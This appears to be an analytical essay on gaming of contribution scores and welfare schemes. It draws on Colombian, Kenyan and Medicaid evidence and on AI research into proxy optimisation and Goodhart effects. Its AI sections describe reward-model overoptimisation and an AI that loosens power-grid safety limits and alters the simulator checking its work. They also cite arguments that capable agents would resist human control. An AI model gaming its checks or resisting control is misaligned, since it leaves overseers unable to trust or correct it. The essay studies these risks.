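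Colombia used a cutoff on a poverty index called SISBEN to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. From 1994, local officials interviewed families about their housing, schooling and income for the index, which ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. The usual cutoff for an urban family was 47. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people.

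The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality did its own interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over time. Camacho and Conover found no such gap in household surveys, where nobody had anything to gain from a low score.

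In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had the same score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in total with highly suspicious similarities in their answers. Some 97% of them scored below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in a national survey. Recalculating the scores would have exposed very little of this, because whoever cheated had apparently changed the answers, and in most cases the recorded answers did produce the recorded score.

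Some families probably lied too, and there were stories of people hiding assets or borrowing children. But thousands of identical interviews are more likely to have come from local officials or politicians. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. There was weaker evidence that the drop was smaller where newspapers sold more copies and where there were more community organisations to keep watch. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the review, cites an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of Colombia's health and social security budget.

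Keeping the formula secret seems to have protected the cutoff for a while, but a council can't easily hide its rules from the people who enter the data. If the subsidy had shrunk gradually as scores rose, lowering a family's score from 48 to 47 would have gained it very little. Lowering it from 70 to 31 would still have raised the family's subsidy, so a gradual subsidy would have reduced the cheating without ending it.

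### Giving less weight to what people can easily change

When a score combines several acts, the council can reduce the weight of those easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues tested this idea in Kenya, where lenders often decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use and paid weekly rewards, and 1,557 people took part.

In some weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour at a random rate, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, so that the researchers could see how easily people changed it. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra US cent per text, but the number of people they called in working hours rose by only about 0.5 for each extra cent per person called. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to manipulate the data than someone at the 10th, according to the 2020 version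 by Björkegren and colleagues.

In later weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. Some guesses came from a standard statistical rule, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. Others came from a rule that predicted how people would respond, using measurements of how hard it was for people to change their behaviour. The researchers told only some participants the exact formula. Telling them reduced the standard rules' performance by 23%, but the adjusted rules' performance by only 9.3%.

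Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compare the two rules for guessing income in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The standard rule deducted 0.50 shillings for each text sent and added 0.66 for each call made. The adjusted rule deducted 0.10 for a text, and another 0.12 if it was sent in the evening, but added 0.53 for a call. Calls are harder to change than texts, so they kept most of their weight. In the town, a visit that the housebound resident confirms by phone should similarly count for more than one that only the volunteer reports.

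The exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), put the two losses at 17% and 6%, though the adjusted rules did better in both versions. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, even before anyone gamed it. The rewards were also small, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if a flat or a school place were at stake.

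A council could run a similar trial by varying the credit for different acts at random, but it would have to interpret the results differently. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anybody richer, so the researchers could treat every change as manipulation. If residents log more hours when hours earn more credit, some of the extra hours may be real, and the council could find out how many only by checking a sample of claims.

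It may be cheaper to start by asking people how they would respond to different rewards. The Kenyan researchers also did this and built rules from the answers. Their model predicted that these rules would achieve about four fifths of the improvement from the experimental measurements when guessing income, but no improvement when guessing intelligence.

### When a rule leads people to improve

Some responses to a rule are welcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn. They describe an approach, associated with Kleinberg and Raghavan among others, in which the designer uses only features that cause the outcome she wants, so that anyone who improves a feature also improves the outcome. The designer may then have to give up features that predict the outcome well but don't cause it.

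Raising the payment doesn't make people improve instead of cheat. In the first model, a resident gives *k* units of real help for every unit she fakes, however much each credit pays. To change that ratio, the council has to make faking harder or choose an act for which doing something useful is the easiest way to earn the credit. A resident can earn credits for attending a first-aid course by signing in and leaving. If she has to pass a practical test in front of an examiner instead, learning first aid is probably easier than bribing the examiner.

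The act also has to cause the benefit the council wants. Someone can honestly pick up litter on a street where the neighbours are lonely without making them any less lonely. The test therefore needs to check both whether the credit requires the act and whether the act improves anyone's life.

### Making basic support depend on contribution

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996. It would pay the same amount to everybody who contributes to society in ways such as paid work, study, looking for work, caring for a child or a disabled relative, and approved voluntary work. People who are retired or too ill to work would also qualify. Like the carer's allowance that XC received, the payment wouldn't rise with the number of hours.

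Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton objected in 2007 that the scheme would be very hard to administer. Officials would have to decide which activities count and then check that people do them, though informal care and much volunteering leave few records. Strict checks would be expensive and intrusive, and would exclude people who contribute but can't prove it. Lax checks would let almost anyone claim, whether or not they contributed.

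The model can include this cost of proof. Suppose faking is fairly easy, with *k* = 1. The best payment is then 5 and net welfare is 25. The council introduces paperwork that raises *k* to 4 but costs an honest resident 2 for every unit she documents. The best payment rises to 8, but after the paperwork a real unit earns her only 6, so she gives 6 units. Net welfare is

60 − 18 − 12 − 8 = 22,

where the 12 is the cost of the paperwork and the 8 is the cost of the faking that remains. The council has cut the faking from 5 units to 2 and left the town slightly worse off.

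The United States has tried such a condition on Medicaid, its public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults to report 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activities. About 18,000 people lost their coverage before a federal judge stopped the scheme in March 2019. Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers found substantial losses of coverage and no measurable increase in employment. A 2019 survey by Benjamin Sommers and colleagues helps to explain this, as it found that more than 95% of those affected already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Very few therefore had any reason to change what they did, but all of them could lose their insurance over a missing report.

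Congress made a similar requirement national in 2025. The federal agency in charge of Medicaid says on its page *Community Engagement* that work, education or volunteering can help people "escape isolation and dependency". States will check people's hours, but not whether they are less isolated. According to El Cronista's *If you’re on Medicaid, a new 80-hour work rule could start* (2026), the rule covers adults aged 19 to 64 in 43 states and the District of Columbia who get Medicaid through its expansion to more low-income adults, or through a similar state programme. They must spend 80 hours a month on work, volunteering or a work programme, study at least half time, or earn at least $580 a month. If a state can't confirm that someone complies, they have 30 days to prove that they do or that they are exempt.

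Parents of children aged 13 or younger, carers of disabled people and people who are medically frail are exempt, but the exemption helps only those who can prove they qualify. The agency expects 2.3 million people to lose coverage in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that the agency expects many of them to be exempt people who fail to provide the documents. According to Mondaq, the projection assumes that 9% of enrolees will lose coverage for not meeting the requirement and another 6% because of paperwork, so the agency itself expects paperwork to cause two fifths of the losses. The Congressional Budget Office expects total losses to be higher, at about 5 million a year after 2028.

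The Medicaid work requirement is due to start on 1 January 2027, and Nebraska introduced it early, in May 2026. But on 13 November 2026 the agency gave states the option of a grace period, as Landi (2026) reports in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. Until 30 June 2027, states that choose it can test their systems without refusing or ending anyone's coverage for not meeting the requirement. They must still check hours and send notices, so they could count how many eligible people they would have cut off before anyone loses coverage. A council could similarly run its score for a year with no rewards or penalties, although residents would have little reason to game it until the rewards began.

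### Credits that people can't sell, and an entitlement floor

If residents can sell credits, the people who can most easily fake contributions can sell credits to everyone else, and a wealthy resident can buy priority without helping anybody. Banning sales limits a faker to the credits he can use himself. A volunteer could still log his shifts in a friend's name for cash, but the ban makes such private deals harder to arrange on a large scale.

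For some goods, the council may not need to measure contribution at all. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing out scarce public resources with tokens that people can't trade. In its main example, drivers bid tokens each day for a place in a motorway's fast priority lane. The highest bidders get in and give up tokens, which the system then redistributes among all the users. A driver who gives way today therefore has more tokens to bid when she is late for a hospital appointment.

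Elokda and colleagues argue that charging money for such things would favour the rich, and that this is one reason people resist it. New York debated for decades whether to charge drivers to enter Manhattan before introducing the charge in January 2025, at $9 instead of the $15 originally planned. Elokda and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the token system maximises the Nash product of people's long-run welfare.

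The example town could use tokens to allocate evening slots at the sports hall. Residents would not have to log good deeds, so they would have none to fake, though the council would need to stop people from opening several accounts. Tokens can share out goods fairly only if the goods become available regularly, because someone who needs a flat now can't wait her turn for the next one. They also give residents no reason to volunteer.

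An entitlement floor is a set of resources that everybody receives whatever their score. Suppose the town shares 6 million of its fund equally and divides the other 4 million according to credits. Every adult then gets 120 a year, and each of the 500,000 credits pays 8 instead of 20. Someone who falsely claims 100 hours gains about 800 instead of 2,000. Volunteers lose money, and some may do less, but the housebound resident who used to get nothing now gets 120.

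Nobody can live on 120 a year, so a useful floor has to keep housing, food, health care and school places out of the score. The records will contain errors, and a cleaner shouldn't lose her home because nobody logged her hours. High stakes also make cheating harder to deter, because a family facing eviction may accept almost any risk of getting caught. In the model, a payment to everyone doesn't change what an extra credit is worth, so the council can add a floor without weakening the incentive if it can afford both.

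### The legal limit in the European Union

A council in the European Union also has to comply with Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans using AI systems to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

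Using hours at a food bank to decide who gets a school place would therefore be legally risky, since the two contexts have little to do with each other. Using the same hours to choose a shift leader at the food bank would be much safer. The scheme may not be protected just because the council only rewards people and never punishes them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, unfavourable treatment means being treated worse than others, and no particular harm has to be shown. If volunteers move up a housing queue, for example, everyone else waits longer.

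The ban covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a clerk who adds up points from a fixed table, and it probably doesn't apply to a simple program that does the same sum. A planner that works out credit values from data or predicts who deserves priority would be much more likely to count as an AI system. A council that replaced its points table with such a planner could therefore bring a lawful scheme within the ban, even if the residents, credits and rewards stayed the same.

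## Why maximising a flawed score harder can lower welfare

A council that replaces its points table with an AI planner can also search far more versions of the scheme. Its staff might compare five or six in a year, most of them close to what the town already does. If the town has 40 activities and the planner can set the credit rate for each at any of 10 levels, there are 10⁴⁰ possible tables, and whoever wrote the score had only a handful of them in mind. The extra search will find better schemes if the score tracks welfare across all of these tables, but the council has evidence only from the few it has tried. The planner will pick the highest-scoring table even if it looks nothing like those.

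### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. The state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and welfare *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. Every attribute uses resources, so beyond a certain point the AI can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum. The designer puts only *J* of these attributes in the objective, and the AI changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as it can go. The objective gives it no reason to preserve the other attributes, which tie up resources it could use to raise the included ones.

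"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement.

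The same formula can describe the town, where the score includes logged volunteering and blood donation but omits unlogged care and friendship between neighbours. Because the formula squares each attribute, raising one takes more resources the higher it already is. Suppose the town starts with plenty of care and friendship but little volunteering or blood donation.

| Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | Score | Welfare |
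|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The planner does a lot of good at first, because the town needed more volunteers and blood. Welfare peaks at 20 and then falls while the score keeps rising. The last step raises the score by 1% but cuts welfare by 12%.

Whether the planner has done harm depends on what the council compares it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that falling short of the best possible result isn't necessarily harmful, and propose comparing an AI with its baseline value, which is what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. If the town's welfare would otherwise have stayed at 16, a planner that stops at a score of 12 has helped, and one that continues to 14.14 has done harm.

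That harm may still be far from catastrophic, since even a robot that knocks over a vase lowers welfare below the baseline. To measure severity, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, roughly the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. If that value is 0 here, the planner has destroyed about 12% of the welfare the town had.

### What the two theorems say about a town budget

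According to Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, if the AI's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute the score omits is at its minimum there. If unlogged care were still above its minimum, the AI could cut it slightly, put the freed resources into volunteering and get a higher score, so that state wouldn't be final. The final state isn't necessarily bad, because if the score omitted only something trivial, driving it to its minimum might be the right decision.

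For any level of welfare *u*, however low, Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which maximising any objective that omits an attribute will eventually take welfare down to *u* or below. First, for every level of welfare, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least some incomplete objectives.

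Diminishing returns are a common reason for the set to be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained from raising it, divided by the resources this takes. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, every extra unit uses at least a fixed amount of resources, and both welfare and resource use are sums of separate contributions from each attribute.

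Theorem 1 applies to the town if the planner can move time and money between activities. The town probably satisfies the compactness condition too, since its fund and its residents' hours are limited and the hundredth hour of litter picking does less good than the first. It is less certain that the town satisfies the condition on the minimum. Hours of care can't go below zero, so welfare in the table stops falling at 14.14.

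Whether reducing care to zero is enough to cause the worst outcomes in Theorem 2 depends on what residents relied on it for. Missing a chat with a neighbour is a modest loss, but if a housebound resident gets all her meals from the woman next door, losing that care could do more harm than any number of volunteer shifts could make up for. The worst outcomes therefore require the score to omit something residents can't do without. An entitlement floor that covers meals and medical care protects against this by raising the minimum, which leaves the planner much less to take away.

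The model also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources and that the AI controls them all. Both assumptions could fail in the town, because volunteering may lead to more care and residents may ignore the credits.

### Rare loopholes and ordinary errors

Even a score that leaves nothing out can greatly overstate the value of some policies. Suppose each policy's welfare effect, *U*, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals *U*, plus 10 for the 1% of policies that contain a loophole. One of these policies might award credits to club members for being on call at home. Whether a policy contains a loophole is independent of *U*.

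If the planner keeps the top 2% of policies by score, half of them are the policies with loopholes, whose average welfare is 0. The other half are the best of the policies without loopholes, whose average welfare is 2.66, so the overall mean is 1.33. The table compares these results with those for a score that has an ordinary error, drawn for every policy from another standard normal distribution.

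| Policies kept, by score | Mean score, with loopholes | Mean welfare, with loopholes | Mean score, normal error | Mean welfare, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.62 | 1.62 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 5% | 3.72 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 1.46 |
| Top 2% | 6.33 | 1.33 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| Top 1% | about 10 | about 0 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 11.75 | 1.75 | 4.76 | 2.38 |

With normal error, such as that in the volunteers' careless logs, expected welfare keeps rising half as fast as the score, however selective the planner is. With loopholes, moderate selection raises expected welfare more than it does under normal error, but tightening selection from the top 5% to the top 1% eliminates the whole gain.

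An official who tested the two scores on a random sample of policies would struggle to tell them apart. Their errors have almost the same variance (0.99 and 1), and both scores have a correlation of about 0.71 with welfare. The council therefore can't tell from a high correlation across ordinary policies whether a score will still track welfare when an AI system searches hard for the policies that score highest.

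The result in the last row depends on every loophole giving the same bonus. Every policy in the top 0.1% has a loophole and gets a bonus of 10, so the score again ranks these policies by welfare. If the bonuses ranged from 10 to 10,000, the planner would choose mainly by the size of the bonus, and mean welfare would stay near 0. If the loopholes also did harm, mean welfare would fall below 0.

The effect of maximising a flawed score harder generally depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and a later paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi, on how the correlation between score and welfare among the top-scoring options changes as selection gets stricter. If welfare has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation remains useful (benign Goodhart). As the error's tail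 gets heavier, the correlation can fall to zero, so that further optimisation achieves nothing (weak Goodhart), or turn negative, so that expected welfare falls, in some cases without limit (strong Goodhart). The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they are only a guide to other cases.

In the town, the error probably has the heavier tail. A yearly fund of 10 million can do a limited amount of good, but a planner that is free to define credits could multiply the total by 60 by awarding one for every minute of volunteering instead of every hour. A medical research fund might be in a better position because one project in a thousand could be worth more than all the others combined, so even a fairly unreliable score might be worth pursuing hard.

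Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed scoring errors in language models trained on ratings of their answers. Developers often penalise such a model for straying too far from its original behaviour, but the paper's title states that this doesn't solve the problem. A tiny change in behaviour can still raise the score a lot. If a model exploits a loophole worth a million points in one answer out of a thousand, its average score rises by 1,000 while 99.9% of its answers stay the same.

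In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model, an AI model that predicts how people would rate an answer, as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

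When the method was to generate many answers and keep the highest-rated, the large model's rating roughly followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the answers had moved from the original behaviour, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2 and disappears when *d* = 4. The welfare column in the town's first table has a similar shape. But neither the curve nor its peak carries over to a council's score, and the experiment had a judge that the researchers could consult as often as they liked. A council can't measure welfare that cheaply.

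### Does hard optimisation end in catastrophe?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, and should therefore limit it on principle. They give three reasons why training, contrary to common belief, doesn't produce a system that really maximises its objective. A planner can represent only some of the possible rules, it learns from limited data, and its training stops before it has found the best solution. Learning from limited data is the most troublesome because it changes the objective. For example, a planner that has seen only summer records might learn to favour outdoor shifts that nobody needs in January.

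The stated objective also only approximates what people want. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so there is no way to measure how likely very large gaps between the two are. Maier and colleagues conclude that strong Goodhart, in which maximising the score harder lowers welfare, is a plausible default.

That last step is the weakest, because not knowing how heavy a tail is doesn't make it heavy. They expect a heavy tail because the gap can grow in any of the many directions an objective leaves unconstrained. This is persuasive for an AI that can write software, send messages and spend money, but much less so for a planner that can only choose opening hours for the sports hall. They also argue that capable AI agents would tend to resist human control because control lowers the agents' scores, though they acknowledge that some philosophers dispute this. A council has reason to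 worry about half-hour credits whether or not this argument is right.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable AI to make it safe. They study objectives that depend only on the outcome, such as total credits at the end of the year, and not on how the AI achieves it. Imitating a good official is not an objective of this kind, because it depends on the AI's actions.

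Marklund and colleagues compare an AI that knows nothing about a town or its residents' wishes with a very capable AI that knows the town thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary objective. The first will mostly be useless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second could rearrange the town into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes. In their account, the danger comes from the AI's competence. For example, an AI that maintains the software for a power grid might aim to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator meant to check its work.

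Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the objective must contain about people's preferences if a fully capable AI is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. *D* depends on how far the threshold is above the value that misdirected optimisation would produce. The division by *p* reflects the need for fallback plans. If any given good outcome is possible in only one situation in a million, the designer has to identify about a million such outcomes.

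Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose top is 1, and misdirected optimisation produces about 0.01. Then

*D* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

With *p* at one in a million, the minimum is 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short book. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts, perhaps terabytes to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of terabytes for a contingency plan. The theorem is compatible with either figure, and nobody has measured *D* or *p* for a real town.

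The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one tells the AI nothing about another. This is false for most council decisions. If quicker visits help housebound residents on one street, they will probably help on the next. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising in this way doesn't help much, but they use a case in which either all similar outcomes are achievable or none are. A council has thousands of ways to arrange weekly visits. Even if any one timetable is rarely possible, some timetable nearly always is, so *p* for the whole group could be close to 1.

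They also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment, though they agree that updating it as the AI works should make the task easier. The result is therefore most relevant to a planner that searches without limits and keeps the same objective for years.

The paper has a more encouraging result, "Goldilocks' Law", for an AI of limited capability, whose behaviour stays fairly close to a harmless default. However little information the designer can supply, some objective and some positive level of optimisation pressure will make this AI do better, on average, than the uninformed AI. The only requirement is that some harmless defaults might turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that level, or show that a score the council already has would work.

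### How small an error can be and still do damage

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what could go wrong with an AI whose values passed a strict test before deployment. Their simplest model has a finite number of possible states, and the test limits how many of them the AI may value differently from people. If people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough for unlimited optimisation to lead to the worst state available. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The AI agrees with its operators about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash.

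People are safer from a flawed objective when they consider more states perfect. Suppose they consider 100 of 10,000 states perfect. A catastrophic objective must then be wrong about at least 101 states, because it has to undervalue all the perfect ones and overvalue a terrible one. In a continuous world, however, no limit on the size and frequency of disagreements rules out catastrophe, because a spike in the AI's values at the worst point can always be narrow enough to stay within the limit.

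These theorems show that dangerous objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say so themselves. They describe the spiked objective as not particularly natural and expect that a strict test would mostly let through well-behaved objectives. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often training produces each kind. In a council's score, though, something like the spike can arise without any training, such as when a badly worded rule lets a club count every member of a mailing list as a volunteer.

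*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximising a proxy does harm. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell insightful but objects that it covers only objectives with missing attributes. The last model Cross and colleagues present concerns an objective that includes every attribute but gets the trade-offs wrong. They prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, some such objective leads the AI to the worst point on the frontier, which is the set of states where it can't raise any attribute without lowering another. In the town with four attributes, that point has 10 of one attribute and none of the others, which gives a welfare of 10, half the maximum.

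### When a flawed score is good enough

Wrong trade-offs don't have to do much harm. Suppose the town now scores all four attributes but gives volunteering and blood donation twice the credits they should get. A planner that maximises this score ends with 6.32 each of volunteering and blood donation, and 3.16 each of care and friendship. Welfare is 18.97, only 5% below the best possible and well above the 16 the town started with. The council would have to overvalue volunteering and blood donation sevenfold to bring welfare back down to 16. Omitting care and friendship from the score would lower welfare to 14.14, so a rough credit rate for care can be much better than none, if the council can record care without too much intrusion.

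The losses stay small because each attribute takes more effort to increase as it grows, so the planner has a reason to spread its effort. If an hour spent on one activity always takes exactly an hour from another, the planner puts all its hours into whichever earns slightly more credit, as happened when care earned 1.1 credits an hour and volunteering earned 1.

A small reward for the wrong thing can also outweigh the real goal when that goal takes a long time to reach. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple example in which a small reward for an intermediate step makes a maximiser stay at that step forever. Suppose the council values saving a life at 1,000 credits, and a trained first-aider saves one life every 10,000 shifts, which averages 0.1 credits per shift. If each training session earns 0.2 credits, the planner scores higher by keeping volunteers in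 the classroom than by sending them out on shifts.

An incomplete score can be safe to maximise for a while if it measures what the town needs most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective with the right weights on the attributes to which welfare is most sensitive improves welfare close to the starting point, provided the AI doesn't reduce the other attributes without using the resources this frees. When volunteering and blood donation are both at 1, welfare is seven times as sensitive to each of them as to care or friendship, so favouring them improves welfare. At 5, welfare is equally sensitive to all four, and the guarantee no longer applies. The score doesn't reflect this change, because it keeps rising from 10 to 14.14.

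Choosing among more options can also lower welfare. If 1% of credit tables contain a loophole, a planner that chooses among 20 random tables has an 82% chance of seeing none, and the expected welfare of its choice is about 1.5 on the scale used earlier. Among 1,000 random tables, about ten will have loopholes, and the planner will almost certainly choose one of them. If the loopholes vary widely in size, expected welfare is close to 0, about the same as choosing a table at random.

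## What AI systems have done when given a score to maximise

Researchers have let AI systems set the rules of small economies in which simulated workers or paid players stood in for residents. They have also recorded what AI agents do when a program scores their work and the agents can tamper with the scoring. None of these experiments put an AI in charge of a real civic score, so they are indirect evidence about the town's planner.

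### A planner that sets taxes

The best-known AI planner, from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), sets income tax for four simulated workers, who gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. More skilled workers earn more from each house.

Learning happens at two levels. At the inner level, each worker is a program that learns by trial and error to maximise the benefit it gets from its after-tax income, minus the burden of its work. At the outer level, the planner learns which tax rates do best on its objective. It sets a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner can see what the workers earn and own, but not how skilled they are.

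The planner and the workers learn at the same time, because a planner trained on workers with fixed habits would learn nothing about how they respond to tax. This makes training unstable, since a good tax rate can become a bad one once the workers adapt. The researchers therefore let the workers learn without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

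One objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same income. If two people earn 90 and 10, the Gini coefficient is 0.4, so the product is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Two people who earn 30 each also score 60. A planner with this objective would give up to 40% of all income to turn the 90 to 10 split into an equal one. The other objective was an average of the workers' utilities, each weighted by one divided by the worker's income, so in the 90 to 10 split the poorer worker's utility counts nine times as much.

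The planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the next best, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. His formula calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and from how much people's earnings fall when tax rises. Compared with no tax, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. A revised version of the paper, also titled *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), put the gain over Saez's formula at just over 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. For weighted utility, the gains were just over 8% and 2%.

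The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that each worker responds to tax independently. When the rate on high incomes went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the gatherers earned less although their own tax rates had not changed. In a simpler economy without trade, where theory shows that the formula's taxes are the best ones, the planner set almost the same taxes.

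With ten workers, the planner also chose different taxes for the two objectives, and Zheng and colleagues admit they can't explain the planner's tax schedules intuitively. A council that couldn't explain a credit rate intuitively would struggle to defend it to a resident who had lost money because of it.

### How simulated workers avoided tax

The workers learned to avoid tax by moving income between periods, although nobody had programmed them to do so. Suppose a worker pays 40% on the first 100 she earns in a period and 20% on anything above that. If she earns 100 in each of two periods, she pays 80 in total. If she earns 200 in one period and nothing in the next, she pays 60. The most skilled workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes under both the planner's taxes and the Saez formula, which had lower rates on some high incomes. They didn't do it under the American tax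 schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income in one period increases the total tax.

The planner's taxes still scored highest, presumably in part because the planner had learned them from workers who were already avoiding tax. Yearly rules for credits would encourage the same behaviour. If the town capped each resident at 10 credits a year, someone who volunteered for 20 hours in December would have a reason to ask the club secretary to record half of those hours in January.

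But the simulation leaves out the kind of gaming Liu documented in Meritown. Workers can change when they earn, but they can't lie about it, and their work is recorded without going through an official. A planner that copes with tax avoidance in this simulation has therefore had no practice with falsified records.

### The test with human players

Zheng and colleagues also tried one of the planner's tax schedules on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games for a bonus that depended on their after-tax income and the number of houses they built to earn it. The researchers did not retrain the planner, but they divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. They discarded 14 of the 125 games because output was very low, often after a player's connection had failed.

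The planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax, so the 16% lead on that objective did not carry over to people. They beat every alternative on weighted utility. One possible reason the lead disappeared is that the formula had gone wrong on trading, which the researchers had to switch off because players found every version of it too hard to use.

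Some players also blocked other people's access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. The researchers think this seldom benefited the players who did it, but it lowered output for everyone. A council that tested its scheme only on simulated residents could miss tactics that real residents would soon try.

The AI Economist was developed from 2020 to 2022, and its creators wrote that the results weren't ready for use in real policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the findings "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of the taxes depends on the choice of welfare function and because real people can respond in ways the model leaves out. Later simulations included up to 10,000 households, which again learned to avoid tax. In one of them, the planner's policy produced 19 times as much output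 per person as the 2022 US tax schedule. No real country could achieve that by changing its income tax, so the result reflects the simulation's design more than the effects of tax.

### Training a planner on votes

The AI Economist maximised objectives that its creators chose. *Human-centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained to win votes instead. In the game, four people receive coins, often in unequal amounts, and decide how many to put into a shared fund, which then grows. The planner decides how to pay the fund out. People played under different payout rules and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate these choices and votes, then trained the planner to win the simulated players' votes.

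In new games with real people, a majority preferred the planner's rule to standard ones such as equal shares. The rule paid people largely according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, and gave little to those who held back. Under such a rule in the town, a carer who volunteers for one of their two free hours a week would do as well as a retired neighbour who gives ten hours out of 20. But the planner knew how many coins each player had, whereas the council doesn't know how much free time residents have, and they would have a reason to understate it.

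In follow-up work first released in 2024, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to hand out a shared resource that lasted only if people gave some of it back. The planner gave freely when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who hadn't reciprocated. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that worked in much the same way and could be explained to players, who preferred it to the planner.

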